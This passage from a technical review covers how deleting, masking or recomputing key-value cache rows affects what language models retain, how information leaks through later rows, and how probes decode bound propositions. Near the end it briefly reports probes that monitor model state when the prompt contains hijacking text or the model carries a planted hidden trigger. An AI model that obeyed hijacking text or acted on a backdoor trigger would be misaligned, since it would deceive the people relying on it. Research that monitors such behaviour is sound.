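(Full recomputation scores 100 per cent on the questions because the researchers kept only those that the model answered correctly without the misleading passage.)

Delete-and-shift almost always failed on needles. In Qwen3-8B, the main model in the study, it seems to have removed the erased number rather than leaving it in the later rows, but the model didn't answer correctly from the remaining cache. It often gave the correct number together with other numbers that matched neither needle. After an instruction to forget, by contrast, it increasingly gave both the erased and the retained number as the context grew.

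The second needle's rows may still have reflected the presence of an earlier needle, leading the model to look for more than one number. Results in *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts* (2026) fit this explanation. Yu, Zhu and colleagues ran the same kind of needle test on five models and recomputed only 2 per cent of the suffix, choosing passages that resembled the question. This raised exact matches to between 89.6 and 100 per cent. Their method would tend to select the remaining needle, because that sentence contains the key named in the question.

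The misleading passages had a more direct effect. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 822 questions that it had answered correctly without the inserted passage and incorrectly with it. After delete-and-shift, the model still failed on 329 of them, so removing the passage's own rows corrected about 60 per cent of the errors. In about half of these failures, or a fifth of all the questions, the model still relied on the deleted passage, so the passage had also influenced answers through later rows.

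KVEraser reduced the failures to 94 without changing any later row. Those rows still reflected the erased passage, but the trained vectors compensated for its effects on most questions. A model can therefore behave as if a sentence had never appeared while its cache still contains information from that sentence. Such information would no longer count as a representation for those questions under the use condition that Millière and Buckner describe, although the model might still use it for another question.

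### Keeping or rebuilding the later states

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, studied contexts in which a later record replaces an earlier one, and asked about both the new state and the old one. In one context, Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, while Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. An update then names Stanton as the creator. The answer to "Who employs the creator of Abe Sapien?" is Pixar after the update and Dark Horse Comics according to the original records.

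They used 600 such cases, each of which requires combining two to four facts. They removed the outdated records by masking, compaction, recomputation and a fourth method, rebuilding. Rebuilding computes the later rows again with the old records hidden but keeps every position number. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Question about | Nothing removed | Masking | Compaction | Rebuilding | Recomputation |
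|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | old state | 88.2 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 32.7 | 33.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | old state | 85.8 | 80.2 | 81.3 | 60.3 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | old state | 97.0 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 44.8 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | new state | 82.5 | 86.3 | 84.8 | 93.7 | 91.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | new state | 46.0 | 66.3 | 66.8 | 69.7 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | new state | 82.0 | 84.2 | 82.5 | 95.7 | 95.0 |

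The questions about the old state are a good test of whether the deleted record is gone. The remaining text no longer names Mignola as the creator, but after masking the models answered 74 to 82 per cent of these questions correctly. Compaction changed this accuracy by −0.2 to +1.2 points, whereas rebuilding lowered it by 19.8 to 41.3 points. The models must therefore have been getting information about the old record from the later rows.

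Knowledge from training doesn't explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues also asked the questions without any context. Of the questions a model got wrong that way, it answered 72 to 80 per cent correctly with the old records masked, compared with 32 to 57 per cent after recomputation. The correct answers that remain after recomputation may come partly from elimination. If the text mentions two employers and Pixar is the new answer, a model can pick Dark Horse Comics as the old one.

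Rebuilding also controls for distance, because it leaves a gap where the deleted sentence was. Its results differ from those of recomputation by at most 3.5 points in the table, so in these cases changing the distance mattered much less than changing what the rows contained.

The old information often hurt accuracy on questions about the new state. Rebuilding raised the accuracy of the two Qwen models by 7.3 and 11.5 points compared with masking. Llama-3.2-3B's gain of 3.3 points could be due to chance.

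Zhou and colleagues also replaced only some of the later rows with rebuilt ones. In Qwen3-4B, replacing the 30 per cent that had changed most lowered accuracy on the old state from 74.0 to 56.7 per cent, while a full rebuild lowered it to 32.7 per cent. Replacing the first 30 per cent after the old records didn't lower it at all. These results may be compatible with Li's finding that eight positions carry most of a decision, because the rows that change most aren't necessarily the ones with the most influence. When Li recomputed about 15 per cent of the rows, chosen by how much they had changed, Qwen3-8B picked the right action with a probability of only 0.13. A new conclusion added at a few positions may also outweigh an old one that remains elsewhere.

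### A record that is still needed

A record can contain both an outdated detail and one that later text still depends on. In another test by Zhou and colleagues, one record reads "Duration = 12 hours" and a later one reads "Duration = 18; use the earlier unit". The current answer is 18 hours. Hiding the first record hides the outdated number but also the unit.

They tested eight models on 60 such cases. Masking the whole first record made every model favour the new quantity over the old one more strongly, but six of the eight gave fewer complete answers. Qwen3-4B lost 37 of its 60 complete answers, usually because it left out the unit or wrote only "units". Two Gemma 4 models together lost 117 of 120, though in 103 of these cases they first gave the correct quantity and then kept writing until they reached the length limit. When the researchers masked only the number 12, all eight models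 answered all 60 questions completely.

They compared further operations on Qwen3-32B:

| Operation on the first record | Complete answers out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Masking only the number | 60 |
| Masking the whole record | 36 |
| Compaction | 40 |
| Recomputation without the record | 3 |

The low score for recomputation isn't a failure to delete the record. The second record really does need the first, and a human reader of the shortened text wouldn't know the unit either. After masking, the model gave the unit in 36 cases because the later rows could still supply it. (Each attribute in this test always had the same unit, so the model could sometimes guess, but it could have guessed equally well after recomputation.)

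This problem begins in the text, as when deleting the sentence about Charlie changes who "he" refers to. "Duration = 12 hours" gives both a number and a unit, and the next record depends on one of them. An operation on the whole record affects both, so it is fat-handed even if it leaves no trace in the later rows.

Zhou and colleagues found something similar with natural text. They asked 853 questions about the revision histories of Wikipedia articles, nearly all of them about past versions or changes. Hiding every earlier version reduced the share of questions that Qwen3.8-27B answered completely from 68.3 to 14.1 per cent. Hiding only the passages that editors had replaced or deleted reduced it only to 66.2 per cent, since most of the older text was still accurate and useful.

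### When the source's own rows supply the answer

Li's field-only edit had almost no effect on decisions, whereas deleting a misleading passage's rows corrected most of the errors the passage had caused. The difference is partly due to whether the answer repeats the source or must be inferred from it. When Li asked models to look up an attribute almost word for word, the field-only edit recovered 0.25 to 0.63. Recovery stayed near zero when the answer required a second step or when Li phrased the same kind of decision conversationally.

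Mao, Mackey and Lin (2026), in *Contiguity, Not Importance*, tested this distinction more directly by changing a short entry in a text of about 5,000 tokens. In the direct version, the entry contained the answer, such as a registry value. In the derived version, it contained an alias, and the model had to look up the alias's value in a table further down. The table listed values for both the old and new aliases, so its wording never changed.

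Every method Mao and colleagues tried recomputed the changed entry and 32 later positions. For direct questions, the choice of positions made no difference, and even random ones gave a recovery of 0.98 or more. For derived questions, recomputing random positions gave a recovery of 0.00 to 0.08, while recomputing the 32 positions immediately after the entry, which covered the lookup table, gave 0.94 to 1.01. When they moved the table 250 tokens further away, recomputing the text next to the entry gave at most 0.09.

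The 600 cases of Zhou and colleagues show a similar division. In 80 of them, the old answer appeared only in a record that the researchers had masked. With that record masked, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.2-3B correctly answered 5, 9 and 20 of the 80 questions about the old state. After recomputation they answered 9, 10 and 21 correctly, so the later rows gave no measurable help. In the other 520 cases, the old answer was still visible elsewhere in the text, and accuracy was 23.5 to 47.5 points higher with masking than with recomputation. The later rows apparently helped the models choose the right name from the visible text, but rarely supplied a name that was missing from it.

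This rule has exceptions. In a test with longer contexts, about 39,000 to 80,000 tokens, Gemma 4 26B-A4B still quoted outdated records in 96 of 373 answers after the researchers masked those records, down from 242 with nothing masked. A quotation counted only if it included the record's number, subject and old value. Some of the records state real facts, for example that the footballer Artur Boruc is a goalkeeper, so the model may have filled in part of the wording from training. But the quotations disappeared after recomputation, which suggests that the later rows contributed too.

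### Finding a conclusion and repairing it

Li copied the finished rows for the eight positions from a correct cache. Mao and colleagues found that copying the most influential positions from a correct cache recovered 0.92 to 0.97 of the change, but recomputing eight of those positions recovered only 0.01 to 0.21.

This is because a copied row was computed when everything before it was correct, while a recomputed row attends to the old rows around it and can take up the outdated information again. Recomputing an unbroken stretch of text works better because each new row can draw on the new rows just before it. Li also tried recomputing a few influential positions, which was similarly unreliable. About four positions were enough for Qwen3-8B, but more than 64 were needed for Qwen3-4B.

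Yu and colleagues found similar results in needle tests. They scored each later token for its relevance to the question, then used the same scores to choose either individual tokens or whole passages to recompute. When they recomputed 2 per cent of the later rows, the exact-match score was over 80 points higher with passages than with individual tokens in both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. Eight positions may therefore be enough to change a decision, but that doesn't make them a self-contained record that an engineer could update without changing other positions.

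### Model size and the choice of tasks

Most of Li's tests of the mechanism used models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and some used only 12 or 18 examples per model. In Llama-3.1-70B, overwriting the field alone recovered 0.55 of the decision, far more than in the smaller models. That test placed the field in a separately processed memory document, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, Li's summary that the field's own rows drive less than 1 per cent of the decision doesn't hold for every model and task.

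Other results suggest that later states still matter in larger models. Rebuilding lowered accuracy on the old state almost as much in Qwen3-32B as in Qwen3-4B. Yu and colleagues tested models with up to 235 billion parameters. Delete-and-shift worked better in the largest model than in the others, but recomputing some of the later rows still improved it substantially. All of these models have open weights. Outside researchers can't edit the caches of the leading commercial models this way, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown.

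The tasks also make leftover information easier to detect than it would be in ordinary use. Li wrote policies in which one field reverses the correct action. Li and colleagues kept only misleading passages that had caused an error, and Mao and colleagues kept only cases in which the outdated cache shifted the model's preference between the two answers. These choices make sense for studying how the information travels, but the failure rates can't be used as estimates for a typical deleted sentence.

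Yu and colleagues ran a test closer to ordinary use, with questions from four existing datasets, which they chose before seeing how any model answered. They inserted a passage that wasn't needed for the answer, had the model process the document, and then deleted the passage from the cache. Recomputing 5 per cent of the later rows gave nearly the same proportion of exact answers as recomputing all of them.

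## Experiments that keep the text fixed and change the stored activations

Two runs of a model can have the same visible text but different activations in the cache. If the system always picks the most probable token and does its arithmetic in the same way in both runs, any difference between the answers must come from the activations. Comparing such runs is the most direct test of whether the text or the activations carry a piece of information, because deleting a sentence and recomputing changes both. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of masking with rebuilding had this form, and other researchers have built whole experiments around it.

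A difference in the answers shows that the activations influenced them. It shows that the activations carried a particular proposition only if the answers differ in the direction that proposition predicts.

### A hidden status and a visible reference to it

Cai and Cai (2026), in *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, gave models logs of 24 events about registers, which are named items that can be online or offline. One event sets register S to online, and a later one states only that register M mirrors S. The test has four steps:

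1. Write two versions of the log that differ only in whether S is online or offline. The two versions of that event have the same number of tokens, so every later word keeps its position.
2. Have the model process each version in full.
3. From each cache, keep the rows for "M mirrors S" and for a decoy, an unrelated event that mentions a state. Drop the rows for the event about S.
4. Ask for the state of M.

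The remaining text is identical in both runs, so the two runs had to give the same answer when Cai and Cai recomputed the rows from that text. They confirmed this for all 128 pairs in one version of the test. They also chose the decoy's state independently of S, so the model couldn't find the answer by ruling out the visible state.

With the original rows, Qwen3-8B gave different answers within 99 pairs, and in all 99 the answers matched the hidden event. If matching and reversed answers had been equally likely, the probability of a result this one-sided would be about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. Slightly different versions of the test gave 90 matching pairs and 1 reversed pair for Ministral-3-8B, and 80 matching pairs and no reversed pairs for Gemma-4-12B.

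The 99 to 0 count leaves out pairs in which the model gave the same answer twice. In a replication with 256 pairs, the answers followed the hidden event in 130 pairs, about half, and went against it in none. The model gave the same answer in both runs for 125 pairs, and the researchers couldn't score the remaining one. Counting each answer separately, the model was right about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

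The rows could have contained a copy of the hidden word or something closer to its meaning. Cai and Cai compared pairs of words for opposite states, such as "running" and "halted", with pairs of words for the same state, such as "running" and "online". All three models followed the state. Only Gemma-4 also reliably followed the choice of word (52 to 0), while Qwen3 never did. At least in Qwen3, the rows evidently preserved the state but not the exact word.

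Another test used a chain in which one register mirrors S, a second mirrors the first, and a third mirrors the second. With only the first link's rows, Qwen3 answered correctly 69.9 per cent of the time. With only the second link's rows, only the third's, or both together, it did no better than guessing. Adding the first link's rows to the other two raised accuracy to 70.7 per cent. The model seems to have followed the references back to the first link instead of reading the state separately from each one.

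### Information that the model does not report

Whether a model could report the hidden state depended heavily on the wording of the later event. Cai and Cai tried sixteen wordings, half about registers and half about an alert flag whose value depends on a check. With the full text visible, the models answered 98 per cent correctly on average. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the wordings with the source hidden. Each figure comes from 64 items, and guessing would score about 50 per cent.

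| Wording of the later event | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-3-8B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| M follows S | 83 | 81 | 55 |
| M mirrors S | 80 | 89 | 52 |
| M matches S | 64 | 94 | 67 |
| M tracks S | 55 | 45 | 66 |
| The flag was made consistent with the result | 94 | 95 | 47 |
| The flag was written from the result | 52 | 56 | 41 |

Gemma-4's low scores come from a free-response test, whereas its 80 to 0 result comes from a question with a fixed set of options. The format of the question therefore matters as well as the wording of the event.

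A wrong answer could mean that the later event's rows lack the state, or that the model fails to use it. To find out which, Cai and Cai trained probes, small classifiers that try to read a given piece of information from activations. They used logs with two registers in opposite states, and the later event named one of them at random. The later event's rows could contain the right state only if the model had combined the name with that register's state. A linear probe can't make this combination itself because it only adds up weighted components.

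The probes recovered the named register's state with an accuracy of .99 to 1.00 for all sixteen wordings, in four models. The row just before the later event could reflect both states but not the choice of name, and there the probes reached at most .63. The models' own answers were right between 39 and 98 per cent of the time, depending on the model and wording. At the position where the model begins its answer, the probes' accuracy was still at least .92. The rows therefore contained the state under every wording, but the models' answers did not always match it. As Cai and Cai point out, a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information.

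The models' answers also got worse as the hidden content grew. These figures are for Qwen3-8B, with a question that listed the options wherever there were options to list:

| Hidden content | Correct answers (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One of two states | 93.4 | 50 |
| One of four | 22.3 | 25 |
| One of eight | 15.6 | 12.5 |
| A three-digit number | 0 (of 192) | about 0.1 |

On a similar set of items, probes could still tell which of four or eight values was present almost perfectly. They identified the first digit of a three-digit number 45 to 76 per cent of the time, depending on the model, against about 10 per cent by chance. They could also read these values from an unrelated event after the source. Removing the source's rows therefore leaves its information in many other rows, much of it in a form that the model can't report.

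Li found conclusions stored on later tokens, but Cai and Cai found no sign that models stored a conclusion unprompted. When the answer had to be worked out from the hidden event, accuracy was 54.2 per cent, which isn't reliably above chance. It rose to 70.3 per cent when the log included an instruction to work out the verdict at that point. The studies may disagree because they kept different amounts of the cache. Li usually kept every later row, including the words that introduce the answer, whereas Cai and Cai kept only a few events.

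Another experiment compared a passing mention of the hidden item with an instruction to determine the verdict and record it there. Neither stated the verdict. Qwen3-8B followed the hidden event in 6 per cent of pairs with the passing mention and 51 per cent with the instruction. Gemma-4 followed it in nearly every pair even with the passing mention, while Ministral-3 mostly failed to give a usable answer with either.

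### Ordinary dialogue

The register logs are artificial, and the effect largely disappeared in ordinary conversation. Cai and Cai took 1,269 questions about ten long dialogues. For each question, they excluded every turn that stated the answer, and a retrieval system chose five of the remaining turns. Qwen3-8B used key-value activations for those five turns that it had computed either while reading the whole conversation, including the answer, or by reading each turn separately. It answered 17.5 per cent of the questions correctly with the activations from the whole conversation and 19.1 per cent with those computed separately, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

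The test would have detected a five-point difference 86 per cent of the time, but a two-point difference only 24 per cent, so a small effect remains possible. In a related control, the researchers inserted a turn that pointed to the answer. Taking that turn's rows from the full conversation had a detectable but small effect, changing the probability of the right answer by about 1.8 percentage points.

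In these dialogues, altering one fact did change the keys and values of every later turn, by 6.6 per cent on average. This fits the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost surely produce different activations. But turns that shared words with the question changed slightly less than others, so there was no sign that the change was concentrated where it would help answer it.

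Earlier turns can change a model's answers without making them more accurate overall, so a difference between two runs does not show that those turns supplied useful information. Cai and Cai used records of AI agents carrying out tasks and selected the passages most relevant to each of 948 questions. Before prefill, they replaced all the other earlier turns with neutral filler and left the selected passages unchanged. This changed 95 per cent of Qwen3-8B's answers, but accuracy stayed at 16.5 per cent because 57 answers went from right to wrong and 57 from wrong to right.

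### Summaries of hidden reasoning

Reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer, and all of them take up space in the cache. *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary after each one. The system then removes the block's rows from the cache but keeps the summary's rows, which the model computed while the block was still visible. The model continues from the prompt, the summaries and its current block.

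To test whether those rows matter, Kontonis and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write each summary as usual, then discarded the cache and recomputed it from the prompt and the summaries alone, leaving the wording unchanged. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult problems from an American mathematics competition, accuracy fell from 66.1 per cent with the original rows to 50.8 per cent with the recomputed ones.

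The first figure comes from 64 attempts at each problem and the second from only 8. If the attempts are independent, the standard errors are about 1.1 and 3.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain a drop of 15.3 points. A more serious difficulty is that the model was trained only with summaries whose rows it had computed with the block visible, so the recomputed rows were unfamiliar, which may account for part of the drop. The reasoning in the two runs can also differ after the first recomputation, so the drop measures an effect that builds up over a whole solution.

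A second experiment looked for a specific piece of information. Kontonis and colleagues inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block of existing reasoning, whose summaries had nothing to do with the passcode. They then trained a probe to predict each digit from a summary's keys and values, and tested it on passcodes that it had not seen in training. There were three conditions:

- **Direct:** the probe reads the second summary, which could attend to the block with the passcode.
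- **Masked:** the probe reads the third summary, which the model computed after that block was gone.
- **Control:** the probe reads the first summary, which comes before the passcode and can't contain it.

| Condition | Qwen3-8B: digits correct (%) | Qwen3-32B: digits correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 65.2 | 71.2 |
| Masked | 26.7 | 23.0 |
| Control | 10 | 10 |

Guessing would get 10 per cent of the digits right. The masked result means that some of the information reached the third summary through other rows, but most of it was lost on the way. Neither the third summary nor the text it could attend to contained the passcode. If errors in the five digits were independent, the probe would recover a complete passcode from Qwen3-8B about 12 per cent of the time in the direct condition and 0.1 per cent in the masked condition.

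In the masked condition, the probe did little better than chance on the fourth layer of Qwen3-8B (10.8 per cent) but reached 26.5 per cent on the last, as one would expect if the information travels by mixing across layers. Kontonis and colleagues also trained a four-layer model on artificial data and found traces up to seven blocks later. The amount that leaked stayed the same as the model got better at its task, which suggests the leak comes from the architecture and not from anything the model learned.

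The drop in accuracy suggests that the model uses something in the original rows, but doesn't show what. The probe identifies a specific piece of information, the passcode, but the model didn't need it to solve the mathematics problem.

### Passages that keep traces of earlier text

The same effect can occur across requests. In *KV-Repurpose*, Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026) describe a system that stores a document's cache rows and reuses them when the document appears in a different prompt. While developing it, they noticed that information preceding the document in the original prompt sometimes reappeared in the later request.

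The researchers tested this with 100 common surnames. The first prompt began "My name is", followed by the name, a passage, and a request to recall the name. The system stored key-value rows for the passage but not for the name. A second prompt reused those rows and again asked for the name, which appeared nowhere in its text. The model gave the correct name in at least one of three attempts for 35 of the 100 names. When the researchers left the name out of the first prompt, no names appeared in the model's answers.

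This counts a name as leaked even if it appeared in only one of three attempts, so the rate per attempt could be as low as 12 per cent. The first prompt also asked the model to recall the name, and the markers in the published prompt suggest that the system stored the rows for that request along with those for the passage. If so, the request resembles the instruction to record a verdict in Cai and Cai's experiment, and the rows for a typical document might retain much less.

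Earlier text can also leave information more general than a fact in the cache rows of later tokens. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) placed worked examples before a question, then removed the examples' rows and kept only the question's. Accuracy was 58.4 per cent without examples, 63.4 per cent with the examples' rows kept, and 62.3 per cent with them removed, so the question's rows preserved about four-fifths of the benefit. The examples might have conveyed the required format or the kind of task rather than any fact stated in them.

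Rows can also lack information they would normally contain from earlier text. Ikeda and colleagues kept the text of an ordinary prompt but computed each document's rows separately before combining them, so no document's rows could reflect another document. Scores fell from 0.71 to 0.60, 0.80 to 0.50, and 0.61 to 0.40 on three datasets that require facts from several documents, but stayed at 0.42 on questions about a single document. They tested only one model, gpt-oss-120b, but it is far larger than most models in other experiments on the cache.

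### Caches with no text behind them

In all these cases, a model computed the rows from some text, even if part of that text was later hidden. Engineers can also create keys and values directly. In prefix tuning, they train a small number of rows to place before the prompt, as if they belonged to "virtual" tokens, and leave the model's weights unchanged.

*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) used a simplified form of this method to replace long documents. The researchers had the model generate conversations about a document, then adjusted the trainable rows until the model's predictions with those rows matched its predictions with the document in context. The resulting cache, called a Cartridge, has far fewer rows than the document has tokens. On tests with long documents, it performed as well as putting the text in context and used 38.6 times less memory.

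One document was a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few written resources. The book was too long for the model's 128,000-token context. With a Cartridge trained on the whole book, the model scored 11.0 points higher on a standard measure of translation quality than it did with the book's first 130,000 tokens in context.

How the rows are trained also matters. When Eyuboglu and colleagues trained them only to predict the document's next token, the model could reproduce the document perfectly but did poorly on other kinds of questions about it. A model may therefore be able to recite a sentence from a cache without being able to use what the sentence states.

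No row in a Cartridge corresponds to a particular sentence. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) gives the usual compression as 10 to 100 times, so each row stands in for many tokens on average. An engineer who wanted to delete one sentence could not do it by masking a row and would probably need to retrain the Cartridge without that sentence. Whole documents are easier to separate. Eyuboglu and colleagues could place independently trained Cartridges side by side and ask questions that drew on both.

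Models can also pass information to each other through their caches. In Fu and colleagues' main experiment, two models read the same question. A small trained network then converted the first model's keys and values into a form the second could use and added them to the second model's cache. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the first model, Qwen3-0.6B's average score across four benchmarks rose from 37.0 per cent to 48.0 per cent. When the first model instead wrote out its analysis as text, the score was 42.6 per cent.

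Most of this gain came from the added network rather than from a different model's knowledge, since using a second copy of Qwen3-0.6B as the helper gave 46.4 per cent. The remaining 1.5 points are a better estimate of what the different model contributed. This experiment is also weaker evidence than a Cartridge that activations can carry content without text, because both models received the question.

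### What remains of the tokens-only view

In the register experiment, two runs with the same visible tokens gave different answers. This behaviour confirms what the transformer's design already implied, that the formula in *State over Tokens* fails once some of the text that produced the cache is gone. With a Cartridge, there may be no text from which to recompute the cache.

Levy and colleagues, however, were describing ordinary generation, in which the text that produced the cache is still present. These experiments do not bear on that case. Even in the register experiment, the complete log, including the hidden event, determines every row. The tokens-only view is wrong only if "the tokens" means the tokens still visible.

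Text also seems to carry most of the contextual information when agents do realistic tasks. Cai and Cai examined 247 runs in which Qwen3-8B searched for information to answer a question. When they removed the rows of the search result where the answer first appeared, the model still favoured the right answer in 242 runs. In 232 runs the answer also appeared elsewhere in the text, such as in the model's notes. The removed result's influence on later rows raised the log-odds of the right answer by only 1.35 on average, which multiplies the odds by about four, while the search result itself raised the log-odds by 32.3. In the register logs, too, an explicit written record of the verdict was the only kind of later event that worked reliably on all three models.

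But when a system evicts rows or reuses them across requests, not all the original text is still present. In the surname test, an operator who inspected the reused passage would have found no name to delete. Ikeda and colleagues therefore changed their system to compute reusable rows in a separate request that contains no user text.

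## Whether propositions can be read out or stored separately in the activations

A sentence can affect every later cache row and still be separable from the rest of the context, as long as its contribution has its own direction in the activations.

Researchers have tested whether propositions are separable in ordinary models by decoding single propositions from the activations, or by altering one and checking whether the others stay the same. Engineers have also had models process each passage separately, so that the passages don't mix, and measured how much worse the models perform.

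### Tying an attribute to a name

Suppose a context describes Greg as a nurse and Laura as a physicist. To answer a question about Laura's job, a model must keep track of which job goes with which name, not just which words occurred. Researchers call matching names with their attributes in this way binding.

Belinda Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used a linear probe to read each entity's current properties and relations from the activations of two older transformers, BART and T5. Changing those activations predictably changed the text the models then wrote.

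Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, looked for what does the binding. They used contexts that place, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. According to their hypothesis, the model adds a tag to the activations at each name and each country, and the two members of a pair get matching tags. For country *a* in pair number *k*, the activations are

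$$z = f(a) + b(k),$$

where *f*(*a*) depends only on the country and the binding vector *b*(*k*) depends only on the pair. Names have a similar formula. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his.

If this is right, swapping the two countries' tags should make Alice and Bob trade homes. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters:

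1. They ran the model on the context and stored the activations at every position.
2. They compared the activations at the second country with those at the first in 500 sampled contexts, and averaged the differences. The countries varied from one context to the next, so their own contributions cancelled out and left an estimate of *b*(2) − *b*(1).
3. They added this difference to the activations at "France" and subtracted it from those at "Thailand", leaving all the other stored activations as they were.
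4. They asked the model about each person and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers.

This exchanges only the tags. Suppose the first component of a vector identifies the country and the second identifies the pair, so that France is (3, 1) and Thailand is (7, 2). The average difference is (0, 1), so after step 3 France is (3, 2) and Thailand is (7, 1). The first components are unchanged, but France now has Bob's tag and Thailand has Alice's.

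Before the swap, the model correctly answered 99 per cent of the questions about the first person and all of those about the second. After the swap, accuracy fell to 0 and 3 per cent because the model now gave each person the other's city. Swapping the names' tags as well restored the original pairing and raised accuracy to 97 and 99 per cent. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

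The swap changes two propositions at once. Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to changing only one. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations at one country with those of a country from a different context. The model then associated the first person with the new country and still answered correctly about the second person.

Li's field-only edits also replaced one value and kept everything after it, but they mostly failed. The length of the text that followed may explain the difference. Feng and Steinhardt's contexts had only two short sentences, so few later tokens could have stored a conclusion before the question. In Li's account-role prompt, thirty unrelated rules and a list of tools came after the role.

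Erasing a proposition had more side effects than replacing one. When Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the difference between the two pairs' tags from both members of the second pair, all four words had the first pair's tag. This made both pairs ambiguous, and accuracy fell to chance.

The tags seem fairly general. In contexts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones from other tasks. Accuracy was 80 per cent with tags from a task about fruits and 71 per cent with tags from one about coloured shapes. The task's own tags gave 88 per cent, and random vectors gave 31 per cent, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Changing the tags worked more reliably in larger models. On one question-answering task, however, the model used a different mechanism.

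### Looking back from the question

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model uses such tags when it answers. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. The question asks what one of them believes a container holds. Their account for Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, is roughly as follows:

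1. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its type.
2. It copies the marks of the character and the container to the position of the drink.
3. When the question asks about Carla and her container, it copies their marks to the last position. Attention there finds the drink with matching marks and retrieves that drink's own mark, "second".
4. Attention uses this mark to find the word "coffee".

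Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. To test the account, they used a second story that had different drinks and introduced the characters in the opposite order. Its correct answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They copied the activations at the last position from the tea story into the original run, one layer at a time. From layer 56 on, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. Between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer in both. At those layers, the copied activations evidently contained a reference to the first drink rather than the word "tea".

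The character, the container and the drink are all represented in a small part of the vector at the drink's position, which comes close to a discrete record of a proposition. When Prakash and colleagues swapped these records between the two drinks, the model answered with the other drink.

Prakash and colleagues found a different pattern for sentences about who could see whom. Carla's actions affect Bob's beliefs only if he can observe them. They again copied activations, to make the model treat a story in which he couldn't observe them as one in which he could. Copying the activations of the sentence about visibility worked in layers 10 to 23, and copying those of the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. In the layers between, only copying both worked. They propose that the model retrieves the information by matching a mark at the earlier sentence with a mark at the later tokens,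 so changing only one mark breaks the match. In those layers, an engineer couldn't change the proposition by editing only the activations of its sentence.

The experiments used 80 samples, all of which the model had answered correctly. They therefore show how the model succeeds on simple stories. It may track characters and objects less neatly when it makes mistakes.

### Long lists

Marks such as "first" and "second" become less reliable in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied this in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. One of their examples is a list in which Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, followed by a question about Tim. They copied in the activations at the last position from another list, where the question was about Ann, her clause came second, and she loved pie. The model's new answer shows what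 those activations referred to:

- "Jam" means that they referred to the second clause, wherever Ann was (the positional mechanism).
- "Ale" means that they referred to Ann, whatever her position (the lexical mechanism).
- "Pie" means that they pointed directly to the word that had been the answer (the reflexive mechanism).

In lists of 20 groups, the small Gemma model studied most closely relied almost exclusively on position for groups at the beginning and end. In the middle, position alone accounted for only about 20 per cent of its answers, and many other answers came from neighbouring groups. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms partly made up for the weaker positional mechanism there. A formula combining all three mechanisms had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating every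 answer as equally likely.

The mixture also changes with context length. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the positional information nearly disappeared for the first half of the list, except the first group. The lexical mechanism also weakened. They suggest this may help explain why models have trouble with information in the middle of a long context.

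Deleting a sentence's rows may also affect its neighbours because of positional marks. A mark such as "fourth" depends on how many similar clauses came before. If an engineer deletes Pete's rows after prefill, the rows for Tim may still mark his clause as the fourth, although only three remain. In the deletion test by Li and colleagues, the rows for the remaining "magic number" may likewise have marked it as the second of two, which could explain the extra numbers in the model's answers. Nobody has tested this explanation. The lexical mechanism should be less sensitive to such a deletion because it uses the clause's own words.

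### Decoding a proposition and showing that the model uses it

Binding also makes it possible to decode whole propositions. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, first probed each token for a name or an attribute, then paired names with attributes that had similar binding vectors. From the activations for the sentences about Greg and Laura, they could decode WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). They developed the probes on simple templates, but these also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. The method needs a fixed list of possible relations and values, so it can't discover propositions outside that list.

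A successful probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it, as the registers in Cai and Cai's experiments illustrated. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt found that decoded propositions continued to match the context even when the model's responses did not. This happened when the prompt contained text meant to hijack the model, when training had planted a hidden trigger, and when gender stereotypes influenced the answer.

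A probe may also respond to something simpler than the proposition. To check for this, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses separate probes for stories in which objects move between boxes. One set predicts the final location of each of 100 objects, another predicts only which objects are in the queried box, and a third predicts which objects the text has mentioned. In one example, the text mentions a jar that isn't in any box at the end. A probe that still outputs the jar has detected only that the word occurred.

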